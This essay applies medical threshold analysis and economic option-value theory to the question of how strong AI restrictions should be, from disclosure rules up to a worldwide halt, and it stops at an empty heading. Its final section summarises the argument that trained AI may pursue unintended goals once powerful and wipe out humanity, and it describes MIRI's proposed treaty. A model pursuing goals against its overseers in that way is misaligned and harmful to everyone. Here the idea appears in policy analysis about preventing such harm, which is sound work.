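# How drastic should AI safety measures be? Medical decision analysis and irreversible choices

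## How doctors decide whether to treat, test or wait

Advanced artificial intelligence could bring large benefits, and many researchers think it could also do catastrophic harm. People who agree that the danger is real still disagree about how strongly to act on it. The mildest proposals are disclosure rules, which require companies to report what their systems can do and what precautions they take. Compulsory safety testing goes further, because a failed test can delay a release. Limits on pace slow the move from one generation of systems to the next, for instance by capping the computing power used in training. A pause stops work on frontier AI (the most capable systems at a given time) for a set period or until some condition is met. The strongest proposal is a lasting worldwide ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A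 measure's *intervention intensity* is how strongly it restricts AI, and the dispute is about how much intensity current knowledge justifies.

Doctors face a similar problem every day. A patient may or may not be ill, the treatment helps people who are ill but harms people who are healthy, and the test for the illness can give the wrong result. Medical decision analysis deals with such cases, using formulas simple enough to work out by hand.

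People debating AI use two medical comparisons that are easy to confuse. In *restriction as treatment*, AI risk is the disease and limits on AI are the treatment, with the lost or delayed benefits of AI as side effects. In *superintelligence as operation*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom has modelled mathematically, ageing and death are the disease, and building superintelligence is the risky surgery that might cure them. In the first comparison, waiting means leaving AI companies free to carry on, but in the second it means delaying superintelligence while people go on dying of old age. The arithmetic below works for either comparison, as long as it is clear which act counts as the treatment.

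### The treatment threshold

The American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published the basic formula in 1975. It applies when a doctor has no further tests to run and must act on the current probability of disease, p. The formula also uses two numbers that *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) defines exactly. The net benefit, B, is how much better a sick patient does with treatment than without it, side effects included. The net harm, H, is how much worse a healthy patient does with treatment than without it.

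Take a strong treatment with B = 20 and H = 3. Any unit will do if it fits both numbers; let it be months of healthy life. Treating a patient brings 20 months with probability p and costs 3 months with probability 1 − p, so the average gain over doing nothing is

p × B − (1 − p) × H.

The gain is zero when p × B = (1 − p) × H, and solving for p gives the *treatment threshold*:

p* = H / (H + B) = 3 / 23 ≈ 13%.

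The doctor should treat if the patient's chance of being sick is above 13%, and should not if it is below. If she treats 100 patients at this threshold, the 13 who are sick gain a total of 260 months and the 87 who are healthy lose a total of 261, so the gains and losses nearly cancel.

The treatment threshold depends only on the ratio of harm to benefit. If the two are equal, the threshold is 50%, but for a safe drug that works well it can be very low. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a chapter on the method from the US National Academies, says it may be below 10% when antibiotics are used for pneumonia. Suppose the threshold for a disease is 10%, no other treatment exists, and 100 patients each have a 15% chance of having it. Under the formula, all of them should be treated, though about 85 don't have the disease. Even a doctor who calculates perfectly will therefore overtreat some patients,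 harming people who would have done as well or better without treatment. Clinical trials have since measured how much overtreatment early treatment can cause. A strong measure that turns out to have been unnecessary was therefore not necessarily a mistake at the time.

The underlying principle is expected utility. The doctor multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the products for each option, and chooses the option with the largest total. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* defends this principle with an argument that relies on doctors having many patients: no doctor can be right every time, so the sensible policy is the one that produces the most good outcomes over a lifetime of decisions.

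Adding up outcomes also requires a common unit, which in medicine is usually the quality-adjusted life year, a year of life marked down for poor health. The same chapter describes a man with chronic pancreatitis whose internists wanted an operation and whose surgeons did not, because 5% of patients die of it. He could expect to live 20 years with or without surgery, provided he survived the operation, and he judged 20 years in pain to be worth 12 years free of it. Surgery relieves the pain in about 60% of patients. Medical treatment therefore offered him 12 healthy years, and surgery offered 0.95 × (0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 12), or about 16. The chapter gives 16.8 because it leaves out deaths during the operation, but surgery is still the better choice after the correction. The surgeons agreed to operate and scheduled him. A 5% risk of immediate death can be worth taking if the patient's current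 condition is bad enough.

A threshold based on rough estimates can still guide treatment if the patient's probability of disease is far enough from it. Habbema (1995), in *Clinical decision theory*, gives the example of a patient who may have a blood clot in a deep vein. By his estimates, 10% of untreated clot patients die in the short term, compared with 2% of those who get blood thinners, and the drugs kill 1% of patients who have no clot. The benefit of treatment (B) is therefore 8 percentage points of mortality and the harm (H) is 1, which puts the threshold at 1/9, or 11%. If the true ratio of benefit to harm is anywhere from 15 to 1 to 5 to 1, the threshold is between about 6% and 17%. A patient with a 40% chance of a clot is well above that whole range, so the doctor doesn't need a more exact threshold. For a patient with a 10% chance, the decision depends on where in the range the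 threshold falls, and considerations that the calculation left out start to matter.

Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that doctors often define a disease by the event the treatment is meant to prevent, such as a second clot. The calculation then counts the probability of that event twice, once as p and again inside B. They suggest treating the patient's predisposition as certain and asking whether the risk of the event exceeds H divided by the share of events that treatment prevents. If a drug does 1 point of harm and prevents half of all events, treatment is worthwhile once the risk exceeds 2%. The same mistake is easy to make with AI. "A 10% chance of disease" could mean a 10% chance that unrestricted development is dangerous, in which case B has to reflect how often danger leads to disaster. It could also mean a 10% chance of the disaster itself, in which case B must not be discounted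 for that again.

### Choosing between a mild and a strong treatment

So far the doctor has chosen between one treatment and doing nothing. In practice, the alternative to a treatment is often another treatment. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2012) note in *Dual processing model of medical decision-making* that the model's "no treatment" branch can just as well represent a rival treatment. The method can therefore be used to compare treatments of different intensity.

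Add a milder treatment, with B = 12 and H = 0.2. It does a little over half as much for the sick, and costs the healthy about six days instead of three months. Against doing nothing, its threshold is 0.2 / 12.2, or 1.6%. To find where the strong treatment overtakes it, look only at the differences. Moving a patient from mild to strong brings 8 extra months if he is sick and costs 2.8 extra months if he is not, so the switch pays above

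2.8 / (2.8 + 8) ≈ 26%.

It is therefore best to give no treatment when the probability of disease is below 1.6%, the mild treatment between 1.6% and 26%, and the strong treatment above 26%. Between 13% and 26%, the strong treatment is better than no treatment but worse than the mild one. At 20%, for example, the strong treatment gains an average of 1.6 months over no treatment, while the mild treatment gains 2.2.

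Much of the argument about AI makes the mistake of comparing a drastic measure only with doing nothing. Showing that a worldwide halt would be better than no restriction establishes only that the probability of danger is above the equivalent of the 13% threshold. To justify a halt, one must also show that it would be better than the next strongest measure. The gap between 13% and 26% exists only because the mild treatment works. If it gave the sick 4 months of benefit instead of 12, the strong treatment would become the better choice at 15%. People who expect testing rules or pace limits to do little against a real danger will therefore reasonably favor the strongest measures at a much lower probability of danger than people who expect those milder measures to prevent most of the harm, even if they agree about everything else.

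### When to test first

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer's second paper on the subject, adds diagnostic tests and replaces the single threshold with two. The doctor should neither test nor treat if the probability of disease is below the *testing threshold*, and should treat without testing if it is above the *test-treatment threshold*. If the probability is between the two, she should test and act on the result.

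The positions of the two lines depend on how accurate the test is. Its *sensitivity* is the share of real cases it detects, and its *specificity* is the share of healthy people it correctly clears. In the studies that *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* draws on, an exercise electrocardiogram detects about 70% of patients with coronary artery disease and wrongly flags about 15% of those without it. If a patient's probability of disease was 30% before the test, a positive result raises it to 67%, by Bayes' theorem. Of 200 such patients, 60 have the disease and 42 of them test positive, while 21 of the 140 without it also test positive, so 42 of the 63 positive results are correct. Such accuracy figures are uncertain. The chapter lists 13 studies of one kind of scan for the spread of lung cancer, and their estimates of its sensitivity range from 29% to 95%.

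Now give the doctor a test to use with the strong treatment alone, leaving the mild one aside for a moment. It has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, and it costs every patient 0.05 months, about a day and a half. Kohn (2009), in *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds*, finds the two lines by comparing average losses. An untreated sick patient loses the 20 months he could have had, and a treated healthy one loses 3. The average loss for each policy is then:

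- no treatment: 20p
- treatment without a test: 3(1 − p)
- test first: 0.2 × 20p + 0.1 × 3(1 − p) + 0.05

The last line is the sum of the losses from sick patients the test misses, healthy patients it wrongly flags, and the test itself. Setting it equal to the loss from no treatment gives 16.3p = 0.35, so p = 2.1%. Setting it equal to the loss from immediate treatment gives 6.7p = 2.65, so p = 39.6%. Testing first is the best policy when p is between about 2% and 40%.

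This is because outside this range the result could not change what the doctor does. At a probability of 1%, a positive result raises it only to 7%, below the 13% that would justify treatment. At 50%, a negative result lowers it to 18%, which still justifies treatment. Patients with classic angina are a real example. They have a 90% chance of coronary artery disease before the exercise test and 76% after a normal result, and most doctors would start medical treatment at either figure.

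The table shows the average gain over doing nothing, in months, for each policy.

| Probability of disease | Mild treatment | Strong treatment | Test, then strong if positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.08 | −2.77 | −0.19 |
| 5% | 0.41 | −1.85 | 0.47 |
| 20% | 2.24 | 1.60 | 2.91 |
| 50% | 5.90 | 8.50 | 7.80 |

A doctor who has the test and both treatments can do better by using the result to choose between them. When the probability of disease is 20%, giving the strong treatment after a positive result and the mild one after a negative result gains 3.25 months. With this option, testing first is best for probabilities from about 0.7% to 60%, and giving everybody the mild treatment without testing is never best. This holds only if the test is fairly accurate and puts little burden on the patient. When the strong treatment is the only one available, lowering the test's sensitivity to 0.5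 shrinks the range in which testing is worthwhile from 2–40% to 3–21%.

The value of a test can also be measured in months. Health economists call this the value of information. *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions* (Fenwick, Steuten and Knies, 2020) describes how health systems use it to judge whether to collect more evidence before they commit money. For the strong treatment on its own, information is most valuable at the 13% threshold, where the doctor is least sure whether to treat. A perfect test would gain 2.6 months there, the most any test could gain, and the imperfect test would gain 1.8.

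Waiting fits into the same scheme. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* lists observing the patient's course alongside testing as a way to get more information, and the loss from waiting is whatever harm the disease does in the meantime. If the loss from a test rises from a day and a half to a month, the range in which testing is worthwhile narrows to 8–25%. At a little over 1.8 months, no such range remains, and the doctor should decide at once. The testing threshold, the lower end of the range, also shifts in practice. An earlier study cited in *The impact of a rapid home test on telehealth decision-making for influenza* put American clinicians' testing threshold for flu at 5% when a rapid test was available in the office. The threshold was higher over video, where learning more meant calling the patient in for a visit.

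In *active surveillance*, the doctor withholds treatment, tests regularly and stands ready to treat if the condition worsens. This makes sense only if treatment will still work later. Economists use a separate quantity, quasi-option value, for the value of keeping a choice open while learning more. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* explains that the threshold for treatment shifts as a patient improves or deteriorates, because withholding treatment harms a severely ill patient more than a mildly ill one.

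### What doctors do in practice

Doctors' own thresholds are often far from the calculated ones. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) puts the calculated threshold for tuberculosis of the lungs at 2–3%, while most physicians say they would not treat below 20–50%. In one of the studies it reviews, the intuitive threshold of 28 health workers in Rwanda was 52.5%. When the researchers put the participants' own estimates of the harms into the formula, the result was 2.8%, almost the same as with figures from the medical literature. So the participants knew the facts well enough, and the gap arose from how they combined them.

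The gap is wider for clots in the lung. Djulbegovic and colleagues calculate that doctors should give blood thinners once the probability of a clot passes a threshold between 1.6% and 22%, depending on the patient's risk of bleeding, yet most experts recommend treatment only above 95%. But according to *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, many physicians would start the drugs at 5–10% if the patient were allergic to the dye that the definitive test requires. Perhaps doctors demand near-certainty mainly when they believe a test can provide it.

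One explanation is regret. Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2015), in *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making*, distinguish regret of omission, over a sick patient left untreated, from regret of commission, over a healthy patient harmed by treatment. The regret version of the model keeps the formula but replaces B and H with how heavily the doctor feels each error. A doctor who feels harm she causes five times as heavily would use H = 15 in the running example, which would raise her threshold for the strong treatment from 13% to 43%. In the Rwandan study, including regret and cost raised the calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%, still far below 52.5%.

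The dual-process account, from the 2012 paper by Djulbegovic and colleagues, assumes that doctors calculate and feel at the same time. Intuition, in their model, registers only that an outcome is possible and ignores how probable it is. With some rearranging, their threshold becomes

p* = [H + w × (felt harm − felt benefit)] / (H + B),

where w grows with the share of the decision that intuition controls, and equals one half when intuition and calculation have equal shares. Take the strong treatment again. If felt harm exceeds felt benefit by 6 months, the threshold doubles to 26%. If felt benefit exceeds felt harm by 6, it drops to zero and the doctor treats everyone. Two doctors with the same evidence can end up that far apart, and recent experience can be enough to do it: a doctor whose last transplant patient died is often slower to recommend the next transplant. Tsalatsanis and colleagues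 add that a decision-maker who runs on intuition alone has no use for a test, since a test does nothing except change probabilities.

*How do physicians decide to treat* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014) tested these accounts by giving 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians, written cases of lung clots and leukaemia with varying benefits and harms. In both diseases, far fewer participants chose treatment when the harms grew, which fits the broad idea of a threshold. Yet in the clot case with the highest threshold, where the chance of a clot was 50% and the formula still favoured treatment, 25 of the 41 declined to treat. Arithmetic mistakes can't easily explain this, because the researchers had spelled out the rule and most participants already knew decision analysis. The dual-process model matched the choices best across all the cases, but it uses more information about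 each participant than the formula does. In the easiest clot case it matched only 30 choices, while the formula matched all 41. With such a small sample, the study is better evidence that doctors depart from the formula than of why they do.

Sengupta and Panda (2026), in *How Clinicians Think—and What AI Can Learn From It*, argue that the doctors are often right. They say clinicians mostly rank options and act on a few decisive signs, which can be the better method when nobody can measure the values at stake. When the inputs are crude, a small change in an estimate may change the recommended action, so Sengupta and Panda prefer rules that work across a range of estimates. Boland and Lehmann (2010), in *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations*, note that three decades of research have shown physicians to be poor at estimating the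 probabilities that decision analysis needs.

The objection is weaker than it looks when the errors are small. Near a threshold the options are almost equally good, so picking the wrong one does little harm. At 25%, the mild and strong treatments in the running example differ by a tenth of a month. But large errors can do much more harm. If the strong treatment really caused 30 months of harm instead of 3, its threshold would be 60%, and the patients of a doctor who gave it at 15% would lose almost two years of healthy life on average.

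## How irreversible choices change the value of waiting

A doctor who learns next week that she prescribed the wrong tablets can stop them, but a surgeon who learns that he removed a healthy kidney cannot put it back. The threshold formula counts both mistakes as months of harm, but does not account for the ability to act on later information.

Economists studied this problem in decisions about land. A government can put off flooding a wild valley for a reservoir, but it can't get the valley back afterward. Analysts used to replace each uncertain future benefit with its average and approve any project with a positive total. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, argued that planners who expect to know more later should be slower to develop. The French economist Claude Henry published the same idea that year, and Hanemann (1989), in *Information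 and the Concept of Option Value*, explained how it relates to the value of information. Analysts kept using averages, though. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, concedes that this may seem irrational when learning is possible, and counts himself among the analysts who did it.

An *irreversible choice* removes later options or makes them very hard or expensive to restore. *Quasi-option value* is the extra value that keeping an option open has because one expects to learn more before deciding. The "quasi" distinguishes it from an older concept of option value, which depends on people's dislike of risk and can be negative. Quasi-option value is never negative, and it exists even for someone who cares only about average outcomes.

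### A worked example

Suppose a new technology has a 5% chance of being dangerous. Going ahead with it is irreversible and yields +10 if it is safe and −100 if it is not, in any unit of welfare. Never going ahead yields 0. Waiting one period costs 1, because the benefits come later. These numbers are only for illustration and are not estimates for AI. The average results are:

- proceed now: 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5
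- wait, learn nothing, then proceed: 4.5 − 1 = 3.5
- wait, learn the truth, and proceed only if the technology is safe: 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5

If nothing new comes to light, proceeding is better than waiting by 1. If the truth comes out in the meantime, waiting is better by 4. Quasi-option value is the value of waiting with learning minus the value of waiting without it, which here is 8.5 − 3.5 = 5. The loss from waiting is included in both figures, so it cancels out.

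A more general way to get the same number is to subtract the best average result of choosing before the answer is known (4.5) from the average result of choosing afterward (9.5). The difference can't be negative, because a person who has seen the answer can always ignore it.

Real evidence is rarely conclusive. Suppose that waiting provides only a test for danger with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.9. The decision-maker proceeds if the test finds no danger and otherwise gives the technology up. The probability that the technology is safe and passes is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, which contributes 8.55 to the expected value. The probability that it is dangerous and passes is 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02, which subtracts 2. Subtracting another 1 for the delay leaves 5.55. Quasi-option value has fallen from 5 to 2.05, but waiting is still better than proceeding at once.

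The same test has a quasi-option value of zero for a decision-maker who would proceed whatever the result, perhaps because a competitor is close behind or because the money is already spent. If she waits for the result before proceeding, her average payoff is 3.5, which is 1 less than if she had proceeded immediately.

Some decision-makers fall between these cases because they might act on a bad result. If the chance that they would is h, quasi-option value is 2.05 × h. Waiting is worthwhile only if this exceeds the loss from delay, which is 1, so h must be above 49%. With full learning, an h of 20% is enough. A research programme is therefore not enough to justify a pause in AI development on these grounds. Somebody must also be able and willing to extend the pause if the research produces a bad result.

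The next table shows the averages for other probabilities of danger, assuming again that the decision-maker makes the best use of what she learns.

| Probability of danger | Proceed now | Wait for the test | Wait for the truth | Never proceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.80 | 7.02 | 8.80 | 0 |
| 5% | 4.50 | 5.55 | 8.50 | 0 |
| 15% | −6.50 | 0.65 | 7.50 | 0 |
| 30% | −23.00 | −1.00 | 6.00 | 0 |

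Someone who had to choose between proceeding now and never proceeding should proceed if the probability of danger is below 10/110, or 9.1%. This is the treatment threshold again, with giving up the technology as the treatment. If the test is coming, waiting is the best choice when that probability is between 3.3% and 16.3%. If waiting would reveal for certain whether the technology is dangerous, the range is 1% to 90%. At 30%, even a clean test result would not justify proceeding, so waiting for the test would lose 1 unit and gain nothing.

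So far this looks like the doctor's choice between treating and testing first. To see what irreversibility adds, suppose the decision can be reversed. The truth comes out after one period whether or not the technology is in use, and its operators can then shut it down, having lost 10 instead of 100. Proceeding now would yield 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9, compared with 8.5 from waiting. Under these assumptions, waiting is better only if the damage before the shutdown exceeds 20. Two people who agree that the chance of danger is 5% can therefore disagree about waiting because one expects to catch and correct mistakes in time and the other doesn't.

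In *Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1989) applied the theory to a wild relative of maize found in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. Unlike farmed maize, it grows back every year, and breeders hoped to transfer that trait to the crop. They estimated the expected future benefit of developing the land at $3.1 billion and that of preserving it at $0.8 billion, based partly on real supply and demand figures and partly on guesses. They gave preservation a 25% chance of yielding any benefit. The quasi-option value came to $328 million.

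Development looks far better on these averages, but most of its benefit would still be available after a delay, so a planner who waits loses only the first period's benefit. Fisher and Hanemann conclude that she should build now only if the immediate benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than $328 million. A planner who ignored the chance to learn would build for any positive difference.

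The calculation assumes that what the planner learns doesn't depend on whether she develops the land, an assumption Fisher and Hanemann call very important. It is reasonable for the maize, since botanists learn a plant's properties by studying it, and developing the land doesn't reveal them. It is much less obvious for a technology that people may come to understand only by using it, and economists who model learning about AI differ on the point. There may also be an option between waiting and full commitment. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models companies adopting AI and finds that greater uncertainty raises the value of both small pilot projects and waiting.

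### Two different option values

Another quantity is often called option value. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck popularized it in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*, about firms deciding when to sink money into a project. It is how much a firm gains from being able to invest now or later, rather than only now or never. In the worked example with full learning, a decision-maker who can wait can get 8.5, and one who must choose today can get 4.5. The Dixit-Pindyck option value is therefore 4, while quasi-option value is 5.

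Fisher argued in 1997 that the two option values were equivalent. Mensink and Requate (2003), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, found errors in his proof and split the Dixit-Pindyck value into quasi-option value, which is the gain from learning, and the value postponement would have if nobody learned anything. In the example, quasi-option value is 5 and the value of postponement without learning is 3.5 − 4.5 = −1, so the Dixit-Pindyck value is 5 − 1 = 4.

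Fisher was right in some cases. According to Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, the two values are equal when the decision-maker would wait in the first period even with no prospect of learning, provided that both calculations use the same fallback. The values differ when she would go ahead without that prospect, because waiting then means giving something up.

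The difference matters because a positive quasi-option value doesn't show that waiting is right. If waiting cost 6 instead of 1, learning would still be worth 5 to anyone who waited, but waiting would yield only 3.5 against 4.5 for proceeding now, and the Dixit-Pindyck value would be zero. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, recommends the Dixit-Pindyck value as the simpler guide to a decision, since a positive value always means that one should postpone. He finds the quasi-option value more useful for seeing the trade-off, because it keeps the gain from learning separate from the cost of delay. When somebody in the AI debate cites "the option value of waiting", it matters which of the two they mean, because the cost of delay still has to be subtracted from a quasi-option value but has already been subtracted from a Dixit-Pindyck value.

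One of Traeger's examples shows how impatience affects the value of waiting. A project costs 1 and pays either 4 or nothing, with equal chances, so investing today is worth 1 on average. An investor who waits until the result is known invests only if the project succeeds. This strategy is worth 1.5 on average, but the gain comes a period later. Waiting is better as long as the delay reduces the value of that gain by less than a third.

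### When the prospect of learning argues for less caution

When damage is permanent, the prospect of learning more is a reason for greater caution now in some cases, but not all. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, showed that it is for an all-or-nothing choice, such as the one in the worked example. If it is best to hold off when little information is expected, it is also best to hold off when more is expected. He similarly found that a planner who can pave over any share of a stretch of farmland should pave less at first the more she expects to learn.

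In other cases that involve a choice of degree, the prospect of learning more can favor either more or less of the irreversible action. Suppose a person must decide how much to spend this year and expects to learn next year how well her investments will do. Spending is irreversible. Expecting better information gives her a reason to save more, because she will be able to use the savings well, but also a reason to save less, because she will manage better however much she has saved. In Epstein's model, the overall effect depends on her relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value to her as she gets richer. Expected learning makes her save more if this number is below 1 and less if it is above 1, and has no effect if it is exactly 1.

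A firm that must order machines before it hires workers is in a similar position. If workers can easily do the machines' job, the firm will order fewer machines when it expects to learn more about prices later. If they can't, it may order more.

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, applied this reasoning to the precautionary principle, which the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment made famous. Under the principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection against serious and irreversible damage. In their model, a society consumes something that may prove toxic over two periods, and the eventual damage depends on total consumption. Between the periods, researchers learn more about the toxicity. They ask whether society should consume less in the first period when it expects this research than when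 it expects none.

Again there are two opposing effects. Research allows society to adapt its later consumption to the real danger, which makes it better off on average and so less worried about the future. But its later consumption now depends on what the researchers find, which makes the future more variable. A *prudent* society, in the economists' sense, prepares for a more variable future by holding back today. If v is the value society gets from consumption, the two strengths are

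risk aversion: A = −v″ / v′, and prudence: P = −v‴ / v″.

Gollier and colleagues find that expecting to learn more justifies more caution only if prudence is more than twice absolute risk aversion. This condition is also sufficient for small risks, for risks with two possible outcomes and for one common family of value functions. When relative risk aversion is a constant γ, prudence at consumption x is (γ + 1)/x and absolute risk aversion is γ/x, so the condition reduces to γ < 1. Estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, so they don't settle whether the condition holds.

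In their simulations, when γ is 0.5, moving from no information to the most informative research they considered cuts first-period consumption from 10 to 4. If society also can't clean up the substance faster than it decays naturally, consumption falls below 2. When γ is 2 and cleanup isn't limited in this way, better research raises first-period consumption. With the limit, better research lowers consumption in some ranges and raises it in others.

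Economists disagree about how often the exceptions arise. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, in *The Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that the prospect of learning favours caution in more cases than most economists recognise. They agree that it does not when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

For AI, it therefore matters whether a choice is all-or-nothing or a matter of degree. Releasing a system that nobody could recall is close to all-or-nothing, so the simple argument for waiting applies. A cap on the computing power that companies may use each year is a matter of degree, and the expectation that safety research will improve could justify a tighter or a looser cap today. The cap might still have to be strict for other reasons, such as the size of the possible harm. These results concern only how expected learning should change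 the cap.

### Restrictions can be irreversible too

The land planners' problem had only one irreversible option, development, but climate policy has irreversible options on both sides. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for a very long time, so emitting it closes off options. Cutting emissions can be irreversible too, because a country that scraps its coal plants and builds wind farms can't get its money back if warming turns out to be mild. The economist Charles Kolstad made this point in 1996. Gollier and colleagues report that when Kolstad assumes emission controls can't be loosened once in place, precautionary policies stop being the best choice in his model.

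In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (2000), Robert Pindyck treats money spent on a policy as a sunk cost, which favours waiting, and the prevention of permanent damage as a sunk benefit, which favours acting early. The OECD, which advises governments on economic policy, also notes that benefits and policy costs may both be irreversible. Which matters more depends on how much of each loss people could recover later, so theory alone can't settle the question.

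*Irreversible environmental investments with uncertain benefit levels* (Viscusi, 1988) finds that when spending on protection is irreversible, it is generally better to choose a smaller programme than a planner who ignored the future would. But a larger one can be better if the benefit of each unit of protection is going to rise.

A restriction on AI that nobody can lift is an irreversible act in the same sense. A treaty might need the consent of every signatory to change, for example, or a long halt might scatter the research teams that would have to restart the work. Suppose that a halt in the worked example has a probability r of becoming permanent, in which case society pays the 1 for waiting and never gets the benefits. Waiting for the truth then yields

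8.5 × (1 − r) − 1 × r = 8.5 − 9.5r,

which is better than proceeding now only if r is below 42%. If waiting brings only the imperfect test, r must be below 16%. Someone who accepts every other number in the example could therefore reasonably oppose a halt because she expects that governments would never end it.

This objection weakens as the danger grows. At a 15% chance of danger, proceeding now yields −6.5, which is worse than the −1 from a halt that is certain to become permanent. But the possibility of learning then counts against a deliberate permanent ban, which yields 0, while a halt that governments would lift if safety were proved yields 7.5. Quasi-option value is a reason to keep open the options of both proceeding and stopping, and people who cite it in favour of a lasting ban leave out the value of being able to proceed later.

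Gibson and Tang, of the Harvard Kennedy School, suggest treating AI regulation as an investment that includes options to delay, expand, revise or abandon it. They favour erring on the side of caution because the possible harm is close to existential, but they also want regulators to monitor results and reopen decisions as evidence comes in. An expiry date would make a restriction easier to lift. But if the restriction ends on that date whatever the evidence shows, the waiting is wasted, just as it is for a decision-maker who waits for a test result and then proceeds regardless of it.

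### How medicine times irreversible treatment

Doctors face the same timing problem when they decide whether to put off an operation in favor of active surveillance or the less regular checks of watchful waiting. *A Real Options Approach to Watchful Waiting* (Driffield and Smith, 2007) applies the investment theory to this decision. The option to operate later is like a firm's option to invest later, and operating today gives up that option.

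Suppose a patient will lose an average of 10 months of healthy life if his illness is not treated. An operation would cure him, but he would lose 6 months to pain and recovery, so if the choice is between now and never, he should have it. Now suppose the doctor can first observe him for a period, in which he loses 1 month. By the end of it, the illness will either have cleared up or have become severe, with equal chances. If it is severe, he would lose 20 months without the operation. By waiting and operating only in the severe case, the doctor reduces the patient's average loss from 6 months to 1 + 0.5 × 6 = 4 months.

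Waiting helps because the two possible outcomes are so different. If the patient would lose either 8 or 12 months to the untreated illness, the average would still be 10, but the doctor would operate in both cases and waiting would only add a month. Meyer and Rees (2012), in *Watchfully Waiting*, study a patient whose health changes unpredictably from moment to moment and who may recover without help. The doctor's best policy is to watch until the patient's health reaches a critical level and then intervene. They find that more uncertainty about the course of the illness makes waiting more attractive in most cases, though not necessarily if the patient already tends to improve.

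This assumes that the operation will work as well later as it does now. If the patient would lose 12 months instead of 6 when operated on for the severe illness, waiting would mean an average loss of 1 + 0.5 × 12 = 7 months, and the doctor should operate at once. In *restriction as treatment*, the corresponding worry is that governments that wait for clear signs of danger may find limits on AI much harder to impose by then.

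A patient who is certain to need treatment may also have reason to wait, because a better treatment may be on its way. *Irreversible Treatment Decisions Under Consideration of the Research and Development Pipeline for New Therapies* (Shechter, Alagoz and Roberts, 2010) examines this case. Suppose an operation today would give a patient 10 healthy years but rule out any later operation. Each year there is a 20% chance that surgeons will perfect a better operation, which would give him 16 healthy years, but he loses 1 healthy year for each year he waits. Waiting a year and then having the best operation available gives him an average of 0.2 × 16 + 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 10.2 healthy years, slightly more than he would get today. He should wait as long as the yearly chance of the better operation, multiplied by the 6 extra years it would bring, exceeds the healthy time he loses by waiting a year. If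 his condition worsens until he loses 1.5 healthy years for each year he waits, he should have the existing operation now, even though the better one is as likely to arrive as before.

In *superintelligence as operation*, the better surgery would be a safer way of building superintelligence, and the harm from each year of waiting would include the deaths of people who die during it. In *restriction as treatment*, a government might delay a hard-to-lift ban in the hope of a rule that targets the dangerous systems more precisely. It would accept the risks of unrestricted development while it waited.

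## The case for halting frontier AI development now

Some people want governments to stop frontier AI development everywhere, starting now, and to let it resume only when it can be done safely. The best known are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would drive humanity extinct.

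Yudkowsky and Soares are confident that superintelligence would kill everyone because of how companies make AI. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains that engineers adjust billions of numbers until a system's outputs are good, without understanding how the numbers produce them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this shapes how a system behaves in training but not what it will pursue once it has more power. Evolution favored people who liked sugar because sugar contains energy, but people went on to invent sucralose, which is sweet and contains none. A superintelligence with similarly unintended goals would not have to hate people to kill them, just as people destroy orangutans' forests because they want the land. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how the end would come, but they consider the outcome an "easy call", like predicting that a strong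 chess program will beat a human.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) lists Yudkowsky's estimate of the probability of catastrophe as above 95%. At 95%, a halt is the right choice unless the harm from a needless halt would be more than 19 times the benefit of a necessary one. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore don't need to argue that small risks justify drastic action.

Near-certainty is hard to defend for a prediction with several steps, though. Suppose extinction requires that companies build superintelligence, that it isn't friendly by default, that safety research fails to fix it, that no near miss frightens governments into stopping, and that the system can kill everyone. If each step has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five is 59%. At 80% each, it is about 33%.

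### What a halt would involve

Yudkowsky and Soares set out their proposal in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website. Member countries would promise not to build superintelligence or permit work that brings it materially closer. They would put every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, under international monitoring. If sanctions and diplomacy failed, they could destroy another country's AI facilities as a last resort.

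*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by MIRI's technical governance team, proposes a less centralized version led by the United States and China. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), it would prohibit any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. That limit is less than a tenth of what OpenAI's GPT-4 took. GPT-4 was the first model to use more than 10²⁵ operations, and about 30 had done so by 2025. Clusters of fewer than 16 H100 chips could go unmonitored, because even 16 running at full speed would need about two years to reach the limit. People could keep using existing AI, but companies could hardly improve it.

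### A threshold of one in a thousand

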